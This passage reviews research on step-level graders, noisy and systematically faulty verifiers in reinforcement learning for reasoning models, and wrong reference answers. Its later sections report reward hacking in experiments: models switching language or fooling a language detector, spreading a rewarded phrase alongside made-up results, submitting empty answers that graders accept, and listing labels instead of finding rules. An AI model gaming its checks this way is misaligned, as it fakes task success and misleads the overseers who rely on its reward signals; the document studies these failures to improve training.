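The case for step labels became stronger in 2023, when a team at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. A grader trained on these labels helped solve 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems and clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Choosing which solutions to label, instead of labelling at random, made the labels more effective. As Sun and colleagues note, the comparison with outcome supervision used a more capable base model and far more step labels than Uesato and colleagues had, and it tested re-ranking. In Uesato and colleagues' reinforcement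 learning experiments, step and outcome graders had performed about equally well.

### What step labels ask of an annotator

Labelling steps is easier than writing a solution, but it still takes understanding. In solution A, an annotator with a calculator can catch the slip, since 127⁴ + 1 leaves a remainder of 136 when divided by 289. Step 8, which claims that there are no other candidates below 289, is harder to judge because the annotator has to know that each of the four remainders extends in exactly one way.

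Uesato and colleagues avoided this difficulty by showing annotators the reference solution. Even so, they discarded about 20% of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Raters also disagreed during evaluation. The 19.8% trace error in the table is an average, and it would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it and 31.7% if one rater was enough. These were grade-school problems with the solution at hand. An unsolved problem has no reference solution, and the definition of a major mistake includes any step that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. An annotator who knows no route to the solution cannot apply that definition reliably.

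Another way to handle steps that are too hard for the annotator is to reject them. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a step grader for several subjects, count a step as good only if it can be verified from common knowledge, simple calculation or a quick reference, and as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify. This keeps unsupported claims out of the good category, but on hard problems it also penalises correct steps that the annotator can't follow, and a model trained with such a grader would learn to avoid them.

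Process models are also far more expensive than outcome models, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), because they need a label for every intermediate step.

### Training the grader on easier problems

Sun and colleagues took a different approach to the annotator's limits. They collected reliable labels on easy problems, trained a grader on them, and used it on hard problems. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and had only the questions for the hard problems. Their solvers and graders were versions of Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They tested them on MATH-500, and their percentages imply that it has 238 easy and 262 hard problems.

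They repeated the work with two sources of labels. One was PRM800K, which has step labels from people. The other combined MetaMath, a collection of solutions written by ChatGPT, with automatic step labels from the Math-Shepherd project.

For re-ranking, each solver generated up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and a grader trained on the easy levels of PRM800K weighted the votes. The table gives accuracy under majority voting, then under weighted voting. Three of the hard-level scores for weighted voting (24.2, 27.9 and 32.5) are calculated from the overall and easy-level scores.

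| Solver | Grader | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 56.8% → 63.2% | 19.2% → 24.2% |
| 7B | 34B | 56.8% → 66.5% | 19.2% → 27.9% |
| 34B | 7B | 68.5% → 72.7% | 26.4% → 30.7% |
| 34B | 34B | 68.5% → 74.4% | 26.4% → 32.5% |

Overall, the largest solver and grader reached 52.5%, against 46.5% for majority voting. A small grader could still improve a larger solver by about 4 points. A 34B grader brought the 7B solver to 46.3% overall, almost the same as the 34B solver with majority voting, so a better grader made up for a much weaker solver.

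The grader in these experiments is a combined outcome-and-process model, which learns from step labels and from final-answer labels together. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, the combined 7B grader was almost as good as the process model at telling right steps from wrong ones and better than both other graders at telling right final answers from wrong ones:

| 7B grader | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final answers |
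|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

With PRM800K, outcome and process graders performed similarly in re-ranking, though the process grader did slightly better on hard problems. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, but gave no significant gain with Math-Shepherd's labels. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because those step labels already derive from final answers.

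### Reinforcement learning with the grader

Sun and colleagues then trained the 7B solver on rewards from a pure process grader. Of the several algorithms they tried, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that updates the model on its own fresh attempts, was the most dependable. The starting models had been fine-tuned only on easy problems. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem.

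| Training after fine-tuning | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy questions, final-answer reward | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all questions, final-answer reward throughout | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| PPO on all questions, step grader as the only reward on hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

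The last row shows the paper's main result. With MetaMath, it amounts to 34.0% on the whole test set, five problems in 500 more than the 33.0% of the previous best model, which was trained on all five levels.

Most of the improvement came on easy problems. With PRM800K, reinforcement learning with the grader raised the number of solved problems from 99 to 147, but only 7 of the 48 additional problems were hard. With MetaMath, 3 of the 26 additional problems were hard. A hard-level score near 15% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so both gains on hard problems could be noise. With each data set, training on the hard questions as well, using the step grader, led to two more solved hard problems than PPO on easy questions alone.

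The result also depended on the algorithm. Iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of its own attempts, one better and one worse. With only the easy MetaMath questions, it reached 34.0% accuracy on levels 4 and 5, matching the best PPO score. When Sun and colleagues added the hard questions, with the same grader choosing the pairs, accuracy fell to 10.7%, below the model's 14.9% before reinforcement learning.

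### Does judging carry over to harder problems better than solving?

Sun and colleagues reason that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, so an evaluator trained on easy problems should generalize better to hard problems than a solver trained on the same easy problems. As evidence, they cite the advantage of weighted over majority voting, which they describe as larger on the hard levels.

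In percentage points, the grader helps about as much on easy problems as on hard ones. In the re-ranking table, the 34B grader added 5.9 points for the 34B solver on easy problems and 6.1 on hard ones, and the other pairs show a similar balance. The gain is larger on hard problems only relative to the starting score, at 23% against 9%. Among the problems that majority voting got wrong, the grader corrected about 19% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones. The data support the conclusion that a grader trained on levels 1 to 3 is still useful on levels 4 and 5.

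Sun and colleagues' claim that solvers transfer poorly from easy to hard problems is less well supported. Their 7B solver did about as well on hard problems without training on them. After fine-tuning on the easy part of PRM800K, it solved 12.2% of the hard problems, against 9.9% after fine-tuning on all levels and 13.0% after fine-tuning on the hard levels alone. The corresponding figures for MetaMath were 14.9%, 13.7% and 15.3%. The solver's low scores on hard problems therefore don't show that it failed to generalise from easy ones.

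A fair test would compare a grader trained on easy problems with one trained on all problems, and do the same for solvers. The re-ranking experiments all use graders trained on easy data, so they provide no upper limit for comparison. The accuracy figures for the three graders are also not split by difficulty.

The coding experiment allows a somewhat cleaner check. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama, a programming model from Meta, on the introductory problems of a test set called APPS, and trained an outcome grader on the same level. With 16 programs per problem, the 34B model wrote at least one fully correct program for 44% of the introductory problems and 18.3% of the harder interview problems. A random pick would have solved 19% and 5.3%, and the grader's pick solved 30% and 10.7%. The grader therefore closed 44% of the gap between a random pick and the best possible pick on the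 introductory problems, and 42% on the interview problems. At the hardest level, 8 problems out of 100 had a correct program and the grader picked one for 3 of them, which is too few to interpret.

For many level 5 problems in MATH, the solvers never produced a correct attempt, no matter how many times they tried, so no grader could have picked one.

Results with other graders are less encouraging. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a finding by Zheng and colleagues, who built the ProcessBench benchmark in 2024. Existing process reward models typically failed to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. The two findings are compatible, because moving from level 3 to level 5 of one collection is a smaller jump than moving from school competitions to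 olympiads. An annotator who can label only easy problems should expect a grader to work on problems slightly harder than the labelled ones and to lose accuracy beyond that.

### Step rewards against final-answer rewards

In Sun and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, PPO with correct final answers to the hard questions lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 with both data sets, while training with the step grader, without those answers, raised it slightly. The gap between the two was 11 problems out of 262 with PRM800K and 7 with MetaMath. A plausible reason for the imperfect grader's surprising advantage is that a 7B model rarely reached a right answer on a hard question and so seldom earned a reward, whereas a step grader can reward a good partial solution. The two runs also rewarded easy questions differently, so the grader's effect on hard questions may not explain the whole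 gap.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step rewards with outcome rewards for small models, but on GSM8K, which is easy. Step rewards alone raised accuracy from 33.1% to 63.7%, and outcome rewards alone raised it to 53.8%. A blend of nine parts outcome reward to one part step reward reached 49.3%, lower than either alone. If step rewards help, adding a few of them should not lower accuracy by 4.5 points, so differences of that size may come from the training run rather than the type of reward. The 10-point gap between step rewards alone and outcome rewards alone is more convincing, but it is weak evidence about problems the model almost never solves.

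Step scores seem better than whole-solution scores for finding a model's weak spots. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used one grader, without access to the right answers, to flag questions a model could not handle. When the grader scored each step, 70% of the flagged questions were truly difficult, compared with 54% when it scored whole solutions. Both methods caught about 90% of the difficult questions.

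*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit the grader's systematic errors, raising its score without improving its reasoning. An outcome reward that compares answers with a trusted reference is harder to exploit.

### Step labels without an expert

Since experts are scarce, researchers have turned to automatic step labels. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on step grading for systems that look up documents, Math-Shepherd and a later project called OmegaPRM made this possible at scale with rollouts. A program cuts a solution off after some step, a model writes K continuations from that point, and the label depends on the share that reach the reference answer:

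$$\text{score}(s_t) = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}.$$

The method doesn't need anyone to read the steps, but it needs the correct answer to each problem. Its labels reflect both whether a step is right and how well the model can finish from there. Suppose a model correctly finds the four remainders for the AIME problem but reaches the right answer in only 3 of 10 continuations. With a threshold of one half, the program labels this correct step as wrong. Such errors become more common as problems get harder.

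Outcome labels are especially likely to reward invented reasoning in biology, because many of its questions have few possible answers. For example, one question asks whether turning down the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells affects the expression of another gene, ARCN1. If both answers are equally common, a guess is right about half the time. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to train a step grader for such questions from weak labels alone. They generated 351,000 chains of reasoning with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and judged each step in several ways, some using rollouts and others asking a language model for a verdict with different background information. The majority verdict became the label.

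Chan and colleagues then used two measures to estimate which labels to trust. The first is agreement among the labellers, defined as 1 minus the variance of their votes, so five labellers who all agree score 1 and a three-to-two split scores 0.76. The second is the average agreement on the 20 most similar steps in the data, judged by both wording and the genes involved. The two measures divide the steps into four groups. Training draws a balanced mixture of the groups and can leave out labels from any of them. The researchers report that the resulting grader performs competitively with fewer labelled steps, and that selecting labels this way works better than training on all of them.

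This approach handles random errors better than shared ones. If every labeller has the same misconception about a pathway, they will agree with each other, and their verdicts on similar steps will also agree. The accompanying theory assumes that the reliability estimate equals the true probability that a label is right, but annotators cannot confirm this when the problem is beyond their expertise. The language-model judges also saw the correct final answer, so the method suits questions where an experiment has already settled the outcome but nobody has checked the explanation.

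Proofs have no final answer to check rollouts against, so step labels must come from a person or model that can follow the argument, or from a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that trains step graders on the results of such checkers instead of human labels. The checkers need the argument in a formal language, and a mistake in translating it from words can make a sound step fail or a flawed one pass. Outside mathematics, formal checking is often unavailable. *BioPRM* (2026), a step grader for laboratory protocols, instead learns from a purpose-built set of protocols with a label on each step, and gives a separate verdict on the protocol as a whole.

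## Checkers that reward wrong attempts or reject right ones

A checker that only compares final answers avoids the difficulty of judging steps, but it still makes mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right attempts it rejects. The pattern of these errors matters as well as their frequency. Random errors mostly slow training down, but always accepting the same kind of wrong answer can ruin it.

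### The gap between right and wrong attempts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training with GRPO. They assume that the verdict depends only on chance and on whether the attempt is right. Call the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b. A right attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. If a share p of the attempts is wrong, the average reward over all attempts is

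$$q = (1-p)(1-b) + p\,a.$$

For yes-or-no rewards the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so GRPO gives a right attempt an average advantage of (1 − b − q)/σ and a wrong one (a − q)/σ. In the difference between them, q cancels:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1-a-b}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1-a-b.$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of right attempt and one kind of wrong attempt, the share of wrong attempts changes during training at the rate

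$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η sets the size of the updates. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

Suppose a model gets the AIME problem wrong in 90% of its attempts. The table compares a perfect checker with two poor ones that have the same J.

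| Checker | J | Attempts it accepts | Accepted attempts that are right | Average advantage, right attempt | Average advantage, wrong attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 10% | 100% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 20% false negatives, 50% false positives | 0.3 | 53% | 15% | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| 50% false negatives, 20% false positives | 0.3 | 23% | 22% | 0.64 | −0.07 | 0.71 |

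When the checker rewards 50% of wrong attempts, only 15% of the rewards go to right attempts. Training still pushes the model in the right direction on average, because a right attempt earns a reward 80% of the time. But a single group of eight attempts can easily push it in the wrong direction.

Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The slowdown can be much greater on hard problems. In the example, J falls from 1 to 0.3, which suggests a 3.3-fold slowdown, but the gap shrinks by a factor of 5.6 when most errors are false positives. This is because rewarding more wrong attempts raises the standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard problems when J is equal. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, the poor checker with more false negatives has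 the smaller gap.

### Testing the boundary on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems with test cases, treating the test results as ground truth and flipping them at chosen rates. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems with groups of eight attempts, making two passes over the data and repeating each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

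| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the improvement at J = 0.3, perhaps partly because the training program gives no reward to attempts that exceed the length limit. If a deteriorating model writes longer answers, the limit adds false negatives and lowers J further.

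The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by about eight problems out of 594. Rad and colleagues cite their analysis of late training to explain why false negatives did less harm, but under that analysis the model improves faster without false negatives, so they should do more harm. False negatives more likely did less harm because these problems were hard for the model. At a solve rate of 12.8%, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 for the checker with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives.

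The paper claims more broadly that random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. The claim also fails in theory when training includes the drift penalty from DeepSeek's version of GRPO. The model then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty, and a smaller J leaves it closer to where it started.

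Random rewards are an exception to the J = 0 boundary. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the test questions, because it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results for Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence about how well any checker works.

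### How many random errors training tolerates

Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that the checker rejected every right attempt at an affected question and accepted every wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on J.

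For GRPO, errors that affect a whole group are easier to tolerate than the same number spread randomly across attempts. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, but if this happens to 10% of groups, the rewards in the other 90% still rank attempts correctly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being graded wrongly, only 43% of groups of eight contain no errors.

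Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared whole-group errors with errors on individual attempts, using MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 tasks and measured the average share of tests that its programs passed on 90 others. The best score was 0.900 with a clean checker, 0.891 when the checker's verdicts were flipped for whole groups of attempts 10% of the time, and 0.864 (from two runs) when they were flipped for individual attempts at the same rate. In a wider sweep of whole-group errors, average scores near the end of training stayed within a point of the clean baseline at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true difference at 20% could be a loss of 2.9 points.

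El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual rewards in runs that had a drift penalty but no limit on the credit each token could receive. *Checking the Checkers* reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in these runs. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points, so the training set-up caused some of the damage.

Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test outside mathematics and programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards flipped in 30% of groups. Each setting had only one run, and each reported score is from the best checkpoint. In all these GRPO experiments, the errors were redrawn each time a question came up, whereas a wrong stored answer misleads the model in the same way every time.

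### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a training program can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

For the checker with 50% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted attempt now scores (1 − 0.5)/0.3 = 1.67 and a rejected one −1.67. A right attempt, which the checker accepts 80% of the time, averages 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give, but individual scores are much noisier, and the noise grows as J approaches zero.

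The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It multiplies the update from an accepted attempt by b and from a rejected one by b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right attempt and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, or −J, for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely, which indirectly makes right ones more likely.

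GRPO would cancel the backward correction if it were applied before computing advantages. In a group of eight attempts with two accepted, corrected scores of 1.67 and −1.67 produce the same advantages as ordinary rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected scores in place of the advantages.

Both methods assume that error rates are the same for every attempt. The backward correction also needs an estimate of both rates, and it performs worse when the estimates are too high. The forward correction is less sensitive to a wrong estimate, but it still needs the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected attempts to TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter grader. They assume that every attempt the rule-based checker accepted is right.

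Suppose the checker accepts 160 attempts and rejects 640, and TinyV overturns 4 in a random sample of 64 rejections. That suggests about 40 wrong rejections and a false-negative rate of 40/(40 + 160) = 20%. But if TinyV also accepted 5% of the wrong attempts in the sample, it would overturn about three more rejections, and the estimate would rise to 30%. This overestimate grows with difficulty, because nearly all rejected attempts on hard questions really are wrong.

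In one test by Cai and colleagues, the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training. Training without correcting for the checker's errors lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was at least 0.35 for every format, so the uncorrected run should have improved the model according to Rad and colleagues' theory. The prediction failed either because the error rate depended on format or because of something in the training set-up.

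It is also unclear what the corrections fix, because uncorrected GRPO already pushes in the right direction on average when J is positive and errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. If that is right, tuning the learning rate alone might give some of the same gain.

### Errors that depend on what the model writes

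A checker for the AIME problem that tested only for divisibility by 289 would accept the wrong answer 155 every time. This error is systematic, meaning it depends on the content of the attempt. A model can learn to produce or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic checker errors by having models add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task simple enough for the researchers to know the truth at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the open model OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. With a fault-free checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then gave the checker one fault at a time.

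| Fault in the checker | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Random errors on right attempts or on wrong ones, at 20% or 50% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any attempt that contains a chosen word | Plateau or collapse, depending on the word |

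In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up near it. In one exception, reported in *Checking the Checkers*, OLMo finished lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its right attempts. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls below the clean level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, almost every correct attempt failed at first. Qwen then switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, so both got a useful reward again. A model can't escape this way if the checker rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because it has nothing to learn from on that class.

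With the near-miss fault, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned a reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. The model kept what it had learned, because getting a sum approximately right still takes most of the correct steps.

The effect of rewarding a word depended heavily on which word was chosen. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% for the clean run, when the word tended to appear in ordinary, mostly sound solutions. Another word tended to appear when the model wrote out what looked like a computation and then made up the result. Rewarding that word also reinforced the habit, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

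### Why the starting error rate does not predict the outcome

Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and 5% of its attempts, right or wrong, contain a pattern that the checker always accepts. At the start, the false-positive rate is 5%, there are no false negatives, and J is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. But the average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Attempts that contain the pattern therefore have an average normalized advantage of 1.78, and the others average −0.09. Training makes the pattern more common, so the error rate measured at the start stops being accurate. Once the pattern appears in every attempt, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero.

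To predict what happens next, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage that attempts containing the pattern would have under a perfect checker. In the example above, a perfect checker's rewards would average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If 30% of the attempts with the pattern were right, its conditional advantage would be about (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = +0.25. If none were right, it would be −0.5.

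They trained OLMo separately with each of several short phrases as the pattern and compared the results, which depended on the conditional advantage and how common the phrase was at first.

| | Attempts with the phrase are better than average | Attempts with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at the start | The phrase spreads, then plateau | The phrase fades, with little effect |

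All the phrases in this test appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's attempts, so the "rare" ones were rare only relative to the others. Each phrase had only one training run. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would find a fault that it triggers once in ten thousand attempts.

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and halved its accepted range, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This lowered the false-positive rate at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range pulls the model towards overestimating or underestimating, whereas a two-sided range keeps the true answer in the middle.

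Using a perfect checker for one step in ten turned a plateau into something closer to a delay, but preventing a collapse required it for one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept the pattern but learned to combine it with correct work. Trusted verdicts are scarce for problems that the annotator cannot solve, so getting them for half the steps would be difficult.

These experiments use one arithmetic task, small models and faults that the researchers designed. They show that a checker with a low error rate can still be dangerous, but they do not measure how often real checkers have faults that a model can learn to exploit.

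### Model graders against rule-based checkers

Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, while language models used as graders mostly fail by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. J is therefore 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. For a problem with a 10% solve rate, the formula gives gaps of 3.1 and 1.0, respectively.

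Cai and colleagues' training results agree with this ranking. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests. In the column headed "Rules plus appeals", TinyV reviewed attempts that the rules had rejected. The last column adds the forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model as grader | Rules plus appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
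| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The language model was the worse source of rewards for all four models, and it left Llama below its starting point. Appealing rejected attempts should have reduced false negatives, but on its own it scored lower than plain rules for three of the four. TinyV's developers found a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from a similar arrangement, as *Checking the Checkers* notes, but they did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Adding the forward correction to the appeals gave the best average in every row, 1.4 to 2.4 points above rules alone.

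A better grader closes much of the gap with real tests. On MBPP, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, even as the grader's scores for its work kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the correct work, but the small one was worse at rejecting incorrect work. These are single runs, and each grader judged the output of a different model, so they can't establish how good a grader needs to be. VerifyBench, a set of tests for graders, offers a rough guide. Graders with accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than before, and those with 92% or more improved it.

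A grader that is accurate before training can still fail if the model finds a weak spot. *Checking the Checkers* describes 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed because the grader accepted worthless answers, most of them empty. The failures took hold within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the grader on the weak spots prevented the collapses, but a new search found other inputs that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Models can exploit rule-based checkers too. In a study by Helff and colleagues, a checker for logic puzzles tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right label to each example, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule.

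The evidence is least encouraging for graders that have no reference answer. Zhou and colleagues found that such a grader accepted 32% of wrong attempts from weak models but 83% from strong ones. It rejected 49% of right attempts on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. They measured this on fixed sets of attempts, not during training. If the same pattern holds in training, J will be lowest on the problems where annotators most need help.

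Outside mathematics, the ranking of checkers may change. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers to mathematics questions but only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. J can't be higher than the share of right answers accepted, so a reasonably accurate language model could be the better checker for science. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rewards from a weak grader that used a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger grader.

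### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests also make systematic errors, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training, with the main predictions fixed in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each version had five runs, and Zhang used the larger set of tests to score both on tasks that the models had not trained on.

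The original tests inflated rewards during training by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on what the model learned. Training on the larger set of tests gave an advantage of only 0.20 points on unseen tasks, and at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Zhang examined the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones and found that about 48% were definitely wrong, so the advantage was not small because the extra tests were too strict.

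The effect was probably small because the model had no general trick to learn. Each wrong program passed because of a gap in one task's tests, so copying it would not earn a reward on another task. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and training did not make them more common. Two other small models gave similar results. This explanation fits the arithmetic experiments, in which the harm came from habits that earned a reward on every problem. But 400 steps is a short test, and a model larger than these, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, might find gaps that they did not.

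Zhang could predict before training which tasks would produce the most false rewards. He drew 16 attempts per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards in training. The method takes little compute, but it needs a stricter set of tests to compare against, and an annotator who can't solve a problem may not be able to write those tests.

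## Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

A checker that compares answers perfectly can still reward wrong attempts if the reference answer is wrong. Unlike the random checker errors above, this error stays the same throughout training.

### How often stored answers are wrong

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a benchmark of unpublished problems that run from undergraduate level to research mathematics (Tier 4). In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and in June it released a corrected version. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The original benchmark had 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the update affected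 42% of the total. It affected 43% of the lower tiers and 38% of Tier 4, so the research-level problems were no worse than the rest. Some corrections changed the wording of a problem, so fewer than 42% of the stored answers were wrong.

Errors in a test set such as FrontierMath distort scores, while errors in a training set can change what a model learns. BIRD is a collection of plain-language questions about databases, each paired with a reference query in SQL, a language for querying databases. Zhu and Kang drew 600 examples at random from its training portion and corrected 372 of them, or 62%, with one researcher proposing each correction and another checking it independently. An audit of BIRD's test portion by Arcwise, which Zhu and Kang checked and accepted, corrected 161 of 498 examples, or 32%.

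BIRD had a reputation for errors before this audit, so 62% is not a typical rate. Mathematics collections can also leave out valid answers. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had apparently got wrong, and for 9% of these problems the stored answer was only one of several.

### Wrong answers the model gives and wrong answers it never gives

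Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong reference answer can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. They call a wrong answer active if the model's attempts can reach it and inactive otherwise.

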